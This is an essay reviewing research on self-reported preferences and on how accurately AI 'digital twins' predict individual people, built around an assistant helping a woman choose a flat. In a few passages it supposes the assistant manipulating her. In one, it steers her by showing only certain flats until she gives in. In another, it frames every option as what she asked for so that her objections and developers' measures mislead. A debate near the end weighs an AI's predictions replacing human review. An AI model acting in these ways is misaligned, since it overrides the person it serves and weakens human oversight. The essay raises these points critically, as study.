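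Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured each model by how factual, safe or creative other participants had found it. People who gave a quality high priority tended to give better ratings to models that others thought were strong on it. On average, this link was about eleven times as large as with the text measures, and it vanished when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. Models that people thought were strong on one quality tended to be those they thought were strong on all of them, but a smaller link remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

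So people who said they wanted factual answers were reporting something real about themselves, even though counting capital letters could not detect it. The effect was modest. A typical difference in priority and quality changed ratings by less than one point on a 100-point scale, while a person's ratings of the different answers in an ordinary conversation spanned about 50 points.

Much of what influenced those ratings did not appear in the survey. Longer answers got higher ratings, by about 5.6 points for a typical increase in length, the strongest effect of any feature the researchers measured. People also thought longer answers were more factual, so someone who wanted facts might favour length without realising it, much as the passers-by favoured the right-hand end of the row.

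The reasons people gave for particular choices followed the same pattern. If someone said she chose an answer because it was helpful, she had usually also rated it helpful, but her reason had little to do with the measurable features of the text. This fits Webber's view that people know what they want through how things strike them. They are reporting how the answer struck them and may not know why it did. However, people gave their reasons and rated each quality at the same time, after the conversation, so they could have adjusted one to fit the other.

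If Ana says a flat felt cramped, the assistant can take her word for that, but it should be less ready to conclude that she needs more floor space. The cause might be a low ceiling, dark walls or the number of people at the viewing. The assistant may find out which by comparing the flats she calls cramped.

### Asking for something specific

People reported their preferences more accurately when they asked for something concrete. Participants in this dataset could comment on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, so the requests predicted ratings people had not yet given. People's priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not detectably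 help predict how much they rewarded length.

The finding has some limitations. The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have identified, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged were not requests. More puzzlingly, requests for shorter answers had no detectable connection with the ratings in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people commented on the whole conversation but rated its opening answers. A request may also be better evidence of someone's lasting taste than of their opinion of those particular answers.

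The personal information that Chen and colleagues tried barely helped to predict which answers a person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding a person's concrete requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information raised it more. Improving the general model, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

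Weights that the researchers estimated from each person's past ratings didn't improve the ordering either, so this result doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them. People seemed to differ in lasting ways, especially in how much they liked length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure those differences person by person. Thirteen lottery choices were much more useful to Ellis and Huang's AI, probably because the lotteries were so alike. An assistant with six years of Ana's messages has far more data, though much of it isn't about flats.

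Research on recommendation systems gives more favourable evidence about how well people can describe their preferences. The usual method, collaborative filtering, recommends things that people with similar histories liked, so it works poorly for new users. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could compete with collaborative filtering when they had little data about a user, including when users had described their tastes in words. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) found that predictions from free-form text about a user's preferences were much better than collaborative filtering when the user's history was short, and remained competitive as it grew.

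Cruz and colleagues got their best predictions by combining the text with the record of what people had done. So, at least with their methods, what someone writes can add information even to a long record of her behaviour. This seems at odds with Lai and colleagues' advice that AI systems should learn from behaviour instead of asking people for their preferences. But Lai and colleagues tested a ranking of four factors, and a page of text can hold much more than that. Someone who writes that she loved a slow film about lighthouse keepers and walked out of a loud one about robots has reported two reactions without having to work out how much weight she gives to pace.

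### What kind of report a correction is

When Ana refuses the third-floor flat, she may be reporting several things at once. By saying "no", she reports that she would rather buy nothing today than buy this flat. If she adds that it is too close to work, she is giving a reason. If she also says that the assistant should never show her anything within a mile of the office, she is stating a rule.

The evidence against self-report applies mainly to the reasons people give for their choices and the rules they use to describe them. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were wrong about why they responded as they did, and the prompts and rankings were people's attempts to describe their choices in general. Her "no" is more like the lottery choices, because she is responding to a particular option. Two lottery choices were as informative as a whole prompt. Flats differ in many more ways than lotteries do,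 so replacing the January list would probably take more than two refusals, but a handful of well-chosen proposals might be enough.

A correction can also redirect the assistant, as when Ana says "somewhere further from the office, please". This is similar to asking an AI for shorter answers, which was the most informative thing people said about themselves in the conversation data. Ana only has to say which way the assistant should change its suggestion, without ranking distance against everything else she cares about.

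People may even be able to improve a general description of themselves if somebody else writes the first draft. In two pre-registered experiments, on moral dilemmas and on films, about 450 people each made choices from which a model inferred a profile of their preferences. After they edited the profile, the model predicted their other choices better. Correcting a description is apparently easier than writing one from scratch. The assistant could therefore tell Ana what it thinks her rule is and ask her to correct it, though it would have to allow for her tendency to agree with plausible suggestions.

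The swapped photographs and Shi and colleagues' study both suggest that tendency, and it is the main reason for caution about corrections. If the assistant introduces every flat as what Ana asked for, she may object less even though it hasn't got any better at choosing flats. It would then learn less about her from her corrections, and a developer who counted objections would think it had improved.

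None of these experiments measured how often a plain "no" goes against what the person would want on reflection, which is the error rate required for the earlier calculations about deference. People can give different answers to the same question on different days, so the rate is not zero. It probably also depends on how close the options are. As the assistant improves, it will stop proposing flats that Ana would obviously hate, and more of her refusals will concern close calls. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the harder choices gave an AI more information about a person than the easy ones did, but it predicted them less accurately, at about 70 per cent against 99.

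## How well AI models predict one particular person

If Ana's assistant could predict everything she would say about a flat, it would learn nothing from hearing her say it. Researchers test how close AI comes to this by building digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. Companies sell twins as stand-ins for people in market research, and some ethicists want to use similar models for patients who can no longer say which treatment they prefer.

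### How researchers build and score a twin

Most researchers build a twin by putting a person's survey answers or an interview transcript into a model's prompt. Some also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on people's answers. The person and her twin then answer the same new questions separately, and the researchers measure how closely the two sets of answers match.

The level of agreement between a model and a person means little by itself. Suppose Ana's digital twin, a model given data about her, matches her answers to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would match about 50. A model that knew nothing about Ana might match 65, because most people give the same answer to many of the questions. If Ana took the survey again two weeks later, she might repeat only 80 of her own answers. On these figures, the data about Ana improved the model's score by 5 points, and the model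 would need another 10 to equal her consistency.

So a twin's accuracy needs comparing with chance, with a model that has no information about the person, and with her test-retest consistency, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked again. (A twin could in principle beat her consistency, since her first answer was itself partly a matter of chance.)

### Two-hour interviews

The best-known early result was favourable to the models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views on society. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey covering subjects such as politics, religion and work, followed by a personality test and economic games played for real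 money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and reported that the twins reproduced people's survey answers with a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent. For each person, this is

$$\frac{\text{share of her answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share of her answers that she repeats two weeks later}}$$

If someone gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions when asked again, and her AI twin matches 68 of her 100 original answers, the twin scores 85 per cent (68 divided by 80). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this score is not the share of answers the twins got right. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70 per cent on the same measure.

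A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and reports raw percentages. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. Twins with both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched 72.8 per cent, and twins with the interview alone matched 69.4 per cent. Random guessing would have matched 35 per cent. Giving everyone the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, would have matched 59.3 per cent, a normalised accuracy of about 75 per cent.

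The distance from 59.3 to 79.5 is therefore more informative than the distance from zero. The best-informed twins covered 13.5 of those 20.2 points, or about two thirds, so by this measure they captured a lot about particular people.

Some of what they learned has little to do with preferences, though. The survey includes questions about people's circumstances, such as whether they have a supervisor at work. If someone says in the interview that she is a full-time student, the twin can infer that she probably doesn't have one. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%.

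In the economic games, where money was at stake, the personal data didn't improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the interview and survey missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when they have something to gain.

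Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates people. The study's design and first analyses came before the company, but the interview transcripts are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check how much the interviews revealed.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study by a group based mainly at Columbia University, tested AI models of individual people, known as digital twins. It started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins built from these answers had already predicted answers to other questions in the dataset with 71.7 per cent accuracy, or about 88 per cent of people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026).

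Peng and colleagues invited the same people back to answer new questions in 19 preregistered studies. The studies covered 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers.

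| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over no personal data and by 0.002 over demographic facts. The second difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The full record improved the correlation more, but with a correlation of 0.2, the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

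Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from the paper, two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics predict 3 for both. Twins given the full record might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the second pair ranks the two people correctly. An assistant like that could correctly predict that Ana minds noise more than her brother does and still be wrong about which street she would accept.

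Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins stayed too close to the answers the model would give for anybody. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another is stereotyping, where twins given the full record answered more like twins given only demographic facts than like the real people. A third is representation bias, where the twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

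The remaining distortions were in the content of the twins' answers, which showed ideological biases. For example, the twins were more willing than people to accept algorithms that screen job applicants. They were also hyper-rational, knowing facts that the real participants didn't know and spotting calculations that they missed. Park and colleagues found the same problem in their economic games, where the twins' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money.

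### What sets one person apart

A twin can score well by knowing how people in general answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated this from knowledge of the individual. Suppose people who view a flat rate it 60 out of 100 on average and Ana rates it 40. Her rating differs from the average by 20 points. Some of that may be because she marks every flat low, some because this one has something that bothers her in particular, and some because of the mood she was in. In general,

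$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}$$

The person signal is how far someone's answers tend to lie above or below other people's across all questions. The person-by-item signal is the part of the remaining difference that the person would repeat if asked again. Noise is the part that changes from one occasion to the next.

Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part from 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8 per cent of the variation around the average answers, the person signal 6.4 per cent, and the person-by-item signal 54.8 per cent. Most of what distinguished people from one another was therefore stable but specific to the question.

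The twins captured about a tenth of this signal, while a person's own answer from four weeks earlier, which the twins were not given, captured 58 per cent. The twins' errors were therefore not mainly due to people changing their answers.

The researchers also compared the twins with a simple baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, although only the twins had information about the person. On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, its accuracy was 92.6 per cent of people's own consistency, compared with 89 per cent for a twin running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Few researchers had made this comparison. Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that used such predictions. Six of them compared the predictions with each person's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how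 accurate the average answer would have been.

The comparison somewhat favors the rival, which learned from other people's answers to the same questions. The twins had also learned something about individuals. When the researchers matched each person with somebody else's twin, the small link between the twins' answers and people's departures from the average almost disappeared. But the result means that a twin can score high on accuracy while having learned little about the person it models. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same with personality questionnaires, where many models' answers stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, for some traits.

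Park and colleagues' best twins, by contrast, beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The most likely explanation is that their data were closer to the questions. Those twins were given each person's answers to the rest of the General Social Survey, which includes several questions each on topics such as abortion and race. In a check with GPT-4o on 100 people, hiding the whole block of related questions lowered the accuracy of twins built from survey answers from 64 to 60 per cent. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues' twins captured about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about government policies, where a person's politics are a good guide, but less than 1 per cent of it on 29 questions about other things.

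A person's preferences about flats are probably also hard to predict from general facts about them. If an AI assistant knows that Ana is a cautious, sociable woman of 38 with a good salary, it can estimate what she can afford and what people like her tend to buy, but it can infer little about whether she would mind living four minutes from her office.

### How a view changes when the facts do

Ana often corrects the assistant when something has changed, such as a new flat on the market or a new bar downstairs. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how a person's opinion responds to a change. They questioned and interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what people may build where), and turned the answers into 1,742 test items.

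On some items, the model had to use the interview to infer what the person currently thought, such as whether more reliable technology would make her more or less favourable to cameras. Alibaba's Qwen-max got 77.4 per cent of these right, slightly less than the best system that combined a model with a search of the interview. On a retest, people gave the same answer 84.8 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 65.8 per cent.

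Other items introduced a new condition. One asked how a person's opinion of cameras would change if the operators kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem. Predictions counted as correct if they fell within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. Even so, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 68.6 per cent of the time. People who answered again matched their own earlier answers 85.7 per cent of the time, and guessing the most common answer was right 58.2 per cent of the time.

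The models often failed to predict that an opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's view would change only 49 per cent of the time, but it predicted the direction of change correctly 89 per cent of the time. An assistant with this fault would keep offering Ana the flat it chose in January even after she took a job across town.

Giving the models more of the interview seemed to improve their accuracy on current views by about 5 points, though with considerable uncertainty, and changed their accuracy on shifting views by no more than 1 point. The interview's topic mattered much more than its length. GPT-4o inferred 74.7 per cent of current views correctly from an interview on the same topic, but only 58.6 per cent from the same person's interview on a different topic, such as healthcare when the question was about zoning. That was almost the same as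 the 58.5 per cent it scored with demographic facts alone.

The human benchmark is uncertain because it rests on only 13 people. Eighteen took the retest, but Li and colleagues dropped five whose demographic answers did not match. The lower end of the statistical range for the 13 is still about 81 per cent, well above the best model. But people who return for a second session and pass a consistency check may be more consistent than the other participants, so the true gap between people and the best model could be smaller.

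### Average favourites and individual ones

An assistant could also learn from people's ratings of what it does instead of from interviews. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to learn from one person's own ratings. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers in 2023 for the dataset that Chen and colleagues later analysed. Each person talked with four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which.

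One version was the ordinary model. The researchers had fine-tuned another on everyone's 2023 ratings together, and a third on the same ratings with an adjustment learned for each person. The last had a description of the person in its prompt. (Most of the models were the small version of Llama, with 8 billion parameters, although some of those with a description were larger.)

On a 100-point scale, people rated the version adjusted to them 5.8 points above the ordinary model, and the version trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the benefit came from learning what people like in general, and the individual adjustment added the remaining 1.5 points. The version prompted with a description did worse than the ordinary model, largely because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

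The original dataset had only about 45 ratings per person, so the small individual gain may partly reflect a lack of data. It may also show that people want much the same things from a chatbot. Participants generally favoured longer, more specific and more flattering answers, and a model can learn these preferences without distinguishing between users.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using her demographics and her own description of her values and of how she wanted an AI to behave. The simulated group's ratings of the four versions correlated almost perfectly with the real group's, at 0.98 or 0.99. But GPT-4o identified an individual participant's favourite version only 40 per cent of the time when it read her four conversations, and 32 per cent when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given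 in the same session, agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

AI can predict populations much better than it can predict individuals, partly because individual errors can cancel out in an average. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 saw a few examples and then predicted how Europeans would answer new survey questions. Moving only about 3 per cent of its predicted answers to a different option would have made them match the real results.

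Average answers are not always easy to predict. On the Columbia group's unfamiliar questions, the twins' average answer differed reliably from the human average for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Still, a model that is right about buyers on average could be very useful to a company deciding which flats to build. But Ana is buying one flat, and errors in a prediction about her are not offset by errors about other buyers.

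### Stronger models or more data

These studies used very different models and measured accuracy in different ways. A rough way to compare them is to measure how far a model with personal data closes the gap between the accuracy of predicting the same answer for everybody and the consistency of the person's own answers.

| What the model predicted | Model | One answer for everybody | With personal data | Person's own consistency | Share of the gap covered |
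|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (Park and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Current policy views (Li and colleagues) | Qwen-max | 65.8% | 77.4% | 84.8% | 61% |
| Changed policy views (Li and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.2% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 38% |
| Twin-2K-500 tasks (Ahn and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% | None |

In all four rows, people's own answers on another occasion predicted their responses more accurately than the model did.

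Part of the gap closes as models improve. Park and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models the interviews with 50 of their participants, using the same prompt each time. Accuracy on the survey rose by 5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol, to 70 per cent. The participants' own consistency was 80 per cent, so two generations of models closed about a third of the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 70 per cent on these people.

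Elsewhere, stronger models have brought little or no improvement. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4.1 on Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. In Li and colleagues' test of changing views, Llama 3.3, an older open model, scored 67.6 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. In Park and colleagues' economic games, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

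The way companies train chatbots may be one reason. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a finding from the Psych-201 benchmark that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes models behave less like people. Developers want an assistant to give good answers, but a twin sometimes has to give the bad answer that a particular person would give.

AI models can predict a person almost as well with much less data about them. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full record with a summary a tenth as long, and the digital twins, AI models of each person, did about as well.

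Information close to the question helps more. This can be the person's own answers or choices on the same subject, as in the survey, the policy interviews and Ellis and Huang's lotteries, or other people's answers to the same question, from which the model can learn which facts about a person matter. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews and survey answers, its accuracy rose from 69 to 75.2 per cent, the best result in the study. The gains from this kind of training do not seem to carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues looked at a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It was much better than an untuned model at telling people apart on those experiments, but about as good or worse on 40 experiments it had not seen.

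### What far more capable systems might do

The twins could have missed the person-by-item signal for two reasons. The person's record may have contained evidence that the model failed to use, in which case a more capable model should do better. Or the record may have contained nothing relevant, in which case even a superintelligent assistant could not do better with the same record. Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

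Some evidence suggests that the models left information unused. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical formula to the same records, using other people's answers to each question as well. It accounted for 15 per cent of the variation around the average answers on Twin-2K-500, against 5 per cent for the twin, and for 9 per cent against 4 per cent on the Columbia studies. Since this fairly crude method accounted for two or three times as much variation, a far more capable AI could presumably account for more still, at least if it knew how other people had answered. It might also have much richer records. The twins had a few hours of answers from each person, while Ana's assistant has six years of her messages.

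The results are good evidence that people could still tell the AI models of 2024 to 2026 a great deal about themselves, but much weaker evidence about what people could tell a system that far exceeds them. A correlation of 0.2 therefore does not establish a limit on what AI can ever know about a person.

But the formula also left most of the stable signal unexplained. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz and dislikes coriander leaf more than most people do. If nothing in her record is connected with coriander, an AI can't infer her opinion of it, however intelligent it is, and will have to offer her some or ask. A superintelligent assistant would be better at choosing what to ask and could often generalise from one answer to many similar cases, but it would still rely on her for that answer.

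The more Ana's new choices resembled her old ones, the sooner her corrections would then stop being informative. After she had turned down a dozen flats, the assistant might predict her reaction to the thirteenth very well. It would have less evidence if she were choosing a school for a child she didn't have yet, or deciding whether to leave the city for a place that had never come up.

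## What would count as an AI knowing better than the person

Suppose an AI assistant predicts with high confidence that Ana wants the third-floor flat, and Ana says she doesn't. To say that the assistant knows better, we need a standard that could show that its prediction is right and Ana is wrong. Most tests of digital twins don't provide one, because they treat the person's own answers as correct and so count any prediction that differs from them as an error.

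Ana's present report could be mistaken by at least four standards: what she later chooses, how satisfied she later is, what she would endorse after thinking it over, and what an idealised version of her would want. These can conflict. Ana might buy a similar flat in May, live there happily for years, and still believe, whenever she thinks about it, that she should have held out for somewhere further from work.

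### What she chooses later

By this standard, outsiders can already beat people's own reports. Using data on 29,403 people from three elections, Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared what people told telephone pollsters about whether they would vote with official records of whether they did. Many who said they would vote didn't, and between 29 and 56 per cent of those who said they wouldn't vote did. Records of past voting predicted turnout much better than people's own forecasts. People's memory of whether they had voted in a single earlier election predicted their turnout just as well as their forecasts did, so forgetting their past voting doesn't explain the result.

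Harvard Kennedy School describes related research in which untrained survey callers guessed which people would do as they said. Adding these guesses to people's own forecasts improved the predictions, because the callers could hear uncertainty and deception in people's voices. The callers still relied on what people said about themselves, but they judged how reliable it was better than the speakers did.

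The evidence for this standard is Ana's later choices, which anyone can observe. The assistant could probably forecast better than Ana which flat she will buy in May. But that would not mean she was wrong in March about what she wanted. She may want something different by May, or she may choose badly because she is tired of looking. The assistant can also influence her choice. If it forecast that she would buy a flat near her office, and then showed her only those flats until she gave in, its forecast would come true.

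### How satisfied she is

The psychologists Timothy Wilson, who worked on the stockings experiment, and Daniel Gilbert have argued that people care about future events largely because of how they expect to feel. In a 2003 review, they wrote that people try to predict whether they will marry, divorce or have children because they believe these events will affect their happiness. If they are right, Ana's real question about the flat is whether she will be happy there, and she could easily get the answer wrong.

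Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues tested how well women predicted their own enjoyment of five-minute speed dates, as National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it, using either the man's photograph and profile or only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. Each woman then saw the remaining information, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. The predictions based on the other woman's report came closer to the ratings the women gave afterwards. According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concluded that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself.

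The experiment was small, and spending five minutes with a stranger is very different from living in a flat for three years. But an assistant with reports from thousands of buyers has far more of the kind of evidence that helped these women, so it could well know better than Ana by this standard. The evidence that it did would still come from Ana, when she said in three years how content she was.

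Satisfaction is a doubtful measure of what someone prefers, though. Ana might choose a gloomier flat to be near her ill father, knowing that she would be happier in a sunnier one elsewhere. If the assistant told her that she really wanted the sunnier flat, it would be wrong about which flat she preferred, even though it had correctly predicted where she would be happier.

### What she would endorse

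A third standard is the preference Ana would stand by after thinking it over. By this standard, she can prefer the gloomy flat for her father's sake, and she can also be wrong about her preference on the doorstep. Suppose the assistant predicts that she will want the flat once she has read the survey and slept on it, and on Monday she says that she does. Its prediction was then more accurate than her Saturday report, by a standard she would probably accept.

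Ana supplies this evidence too, but the result may depend on what she reads and in what order, and someone has to choose that. If the assistant picks the documents, her agreement on Monday may show only that it is persuasive. A fairer test would have her think the question through several times, with different material and without the assistant's help. If she reached the same conclusion each time, that would be good evidence of what she wants on reflection. But there might be no single answer for the assistant to know if her conclusion depended on what she had read first.

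### What an idealised Ana would want

The fourth standard removes the limits on Ana's time, knowledge and reasoning. An AI's claim to know better than Ana is strongest here, because it knows more facts and reasons better. If the assistant knows about damp behind the wardrobe that Ana hasn't noticed, it can be fairly sure that a fully informed Ana would refuse the flat.

But nobody can interview the idealised Ana. Someone has to decide what she is like, including which of Ana's habits count as errors to remove, and different decisions may lead her to choose different flats. The closest we can get to evidence is to give the real Ana more facts and time, and see whether her answer moves towards the one the assistant predicted. In practice, this makes the fourth standard the same as the third. Even that test is impossible if the assistant claims that Ana would need knowledge she could never absorb.

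The computer scientist Conitzer explores an extreme version of this problem in a series of imaginary memoirs by humans devoted to the interests of ants. The first narrator stops building a bridge for the colony to go and spear an anteater, which the narrator regards as evil incarnate. Conitzer asks what these humans would have to be like for the ants to consider them a success, and finds no completely satisfactory answer. One difficulty is that an ant that understood everything humans know might no longer want what ants want. Unlike the ants, Ana can ask the assistant to explain itself and can reject the explanation.

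### Checking a report without a second witness

Three of the standards depend on something Ana does or says, and so does the fourth once anyone tries to apply it. This is partly because of what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the problem of calibration. *Calibrating Introspection* (Spener, 2015) quotes Goldman's statement of the problem, which is to find out when introspection succeeds. This means specifying both the conditions under which people can introspect accurately and the kinds of mental state they can be accurate about.

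Introspection is harder to check than an ordinary instrument. An engineer can check a suspect thermometer against a good one, but someone who wants to check a report of pain against a brain scan must first know which brain activity goes with pain, and researchers can learn that only by scanning people who say they are in pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman concludes that we can check introspection only by using it and seeing whether its results fit with one another and with other evidence. There is no agreed way to weigh introspection against other evidence when they conflict. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studied introspective reports together and still disagreed at the end about how reliable such reports were.

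Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of someone's choices isn't enough to identify which were mistakes. Preferences may therefore be no easier to check than pain, even though they lead to choices that anyone can see. An assistant might also try to measure Ana's contentment without asking her, by recording, say, how well she sleeps. But her sleep is evidence of contentment only because people who sleep badly tend to say they are less content, so the assistant would still be relying on other people's reports.

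Ana's reports are still open to correction. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with touch in obvious cases, and then used them to correct touch in others. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench beside it, but a thermometer shows that they are at the same temperature. An AI that had learned from many human reports could similarly overrule one of them. It could not overrule all of them, because then nothing would show that it was measuring preferences. People could also check thermometers against freezing and boiling water, but a measure of preferences has no comparable check.

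In *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013), Schwitzgebel, a prominent sceptic about introspection, calls himself its "despairing and conflicted friend" and says that its real enemies are people who think they have a far better way to learn what they care about. A sufficiently good model of Ana would be a better way. But before she could dismiss her own impressions in its favour, she would need some reason to believe the model was better, and she would have to check it partly against those impressions.

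Spener proposes to make progress by looking at what people can do. Someone in a restaurant has to choose between a large pizza and a small one, and does so partly by judging how hungry she feels. If she can generally order the right size, and her judgements of her hunger help to explain how, then we have reason to trust those judgements. The same argument would support Ana's feelings at viewings if they helped to explain why she keeps ending up in homes that suit her. It would support them less if she kept moving out after six months. But whether the pizza was the right size depends on whether the eater was satisfied, so this test also leans on the person. (It doesn't lean on her in every case. Spener also discusses a birdwatcher who focuses binoculars by judging how blurred things look, and a companion could check whether she had identified the bird correctly.)

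In later work that the encyclopedia summarises, Spener argues that the answer also depends on how someone is introspecting. Attending to a feeling now, being passively aware of it, and remembering it later each have different weaknesses. This suggests that an assistant could most easily do better than Ana when she is remembering a past feeling. If she remembers loving the flat by the canal, but her messages from those years are full of complaints about it, the assistant has good grounds to doubt her memory. It has no comparable grounds to doubt the dread she feels in the kitchen now.

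### Bridgers and Steiner

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., December 2024), a post about combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI systems, argues that people will probably always need to confirm that AI systems act in line with human values. It describes values as a "slice" of data on which humans are by definition more accurate than AI. It also argues that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

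Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, disagreed in the comments. Steiner pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts. Someone may even give an answer and then, when asked about it, say that a different process, perhaps an AI, would have got it right. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values. Steiner also expected AI to learn to predict human behaviour in new situations, in which case nobody could rely on its ignorance of people to keep it open to correction.

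Sophie Bridgers replied for the authors that people can be inaccurate in practice, for example when they are short of time. The claim was meant to be about what makes something a human value. People have to hold it, and if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action was not in line with human values. Bridgers suggested that it would have been clearer to call people the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to extract. Steiner agreed.

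They still disagreed about what followed. Bridgers wanted to improve people's judgements. A carefully chosen group could discuss a series of questions, an AI could turn their answers into a draft constitution for itself, and the group could then criticise the draft while the AI pointed out inconsistencies in their criticisms. Steiner thought making people more accurate was a poor main plan, because their conclusions change with things as arbitrary as what they have read. Steiner thought it would be better to learn an account of human values that allows for people's inconsistency. Steiner also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that was good enough at predicting physical systems could accurately predict the committee's verdict and use the prediction as feedback, without the committee needing to meet.

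Bridgers asked how anyone would know that an AI was accurate about a person's preferences. People would have to supply some of the evidence, though they might supply less as the AI proved accurate. They would also have to check it from time to time, because people's values change and the AI might behave differently once it was in use.

### The source of the standard need not predict it best

Steiner is right that Bridgers's definition doesn't make people the best predictors of their own verdicts. The voters in Rogers and Aida's study determined by their own actions whether they had voted, and their records still predicted this better than they did. A small calculation shows how this can happen even to someone who knows her own mind well. Suppose that whenever Ana has to choose between two particular flats, she picks the light one nine times in ten and the quiet one otherwise, depending on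 her mood. Her answer tomorrow is the standard. If she predicts that she will give the same answer as today, she will be right with probability

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

An assistant that has noticed her tendency and always predicts the light flat will be right 90 per cent of the time. It predicts her answer better than she does, although only her answer can make its prediction correct.

Bridgers's question still needs an answer, because Steiner's conclusion depends on the prediction being accurate. The obvious test is to compare some of the AI's predictions with what people actually decide, but this could take a lot of comparisons. An AI that was wrong about one verdict in a hundred would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 checks without a mistake. Ana can't view 300 flats to test her assistant, so she would have to rely partly on how well it had predicted other people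 or her own smaller decisions.

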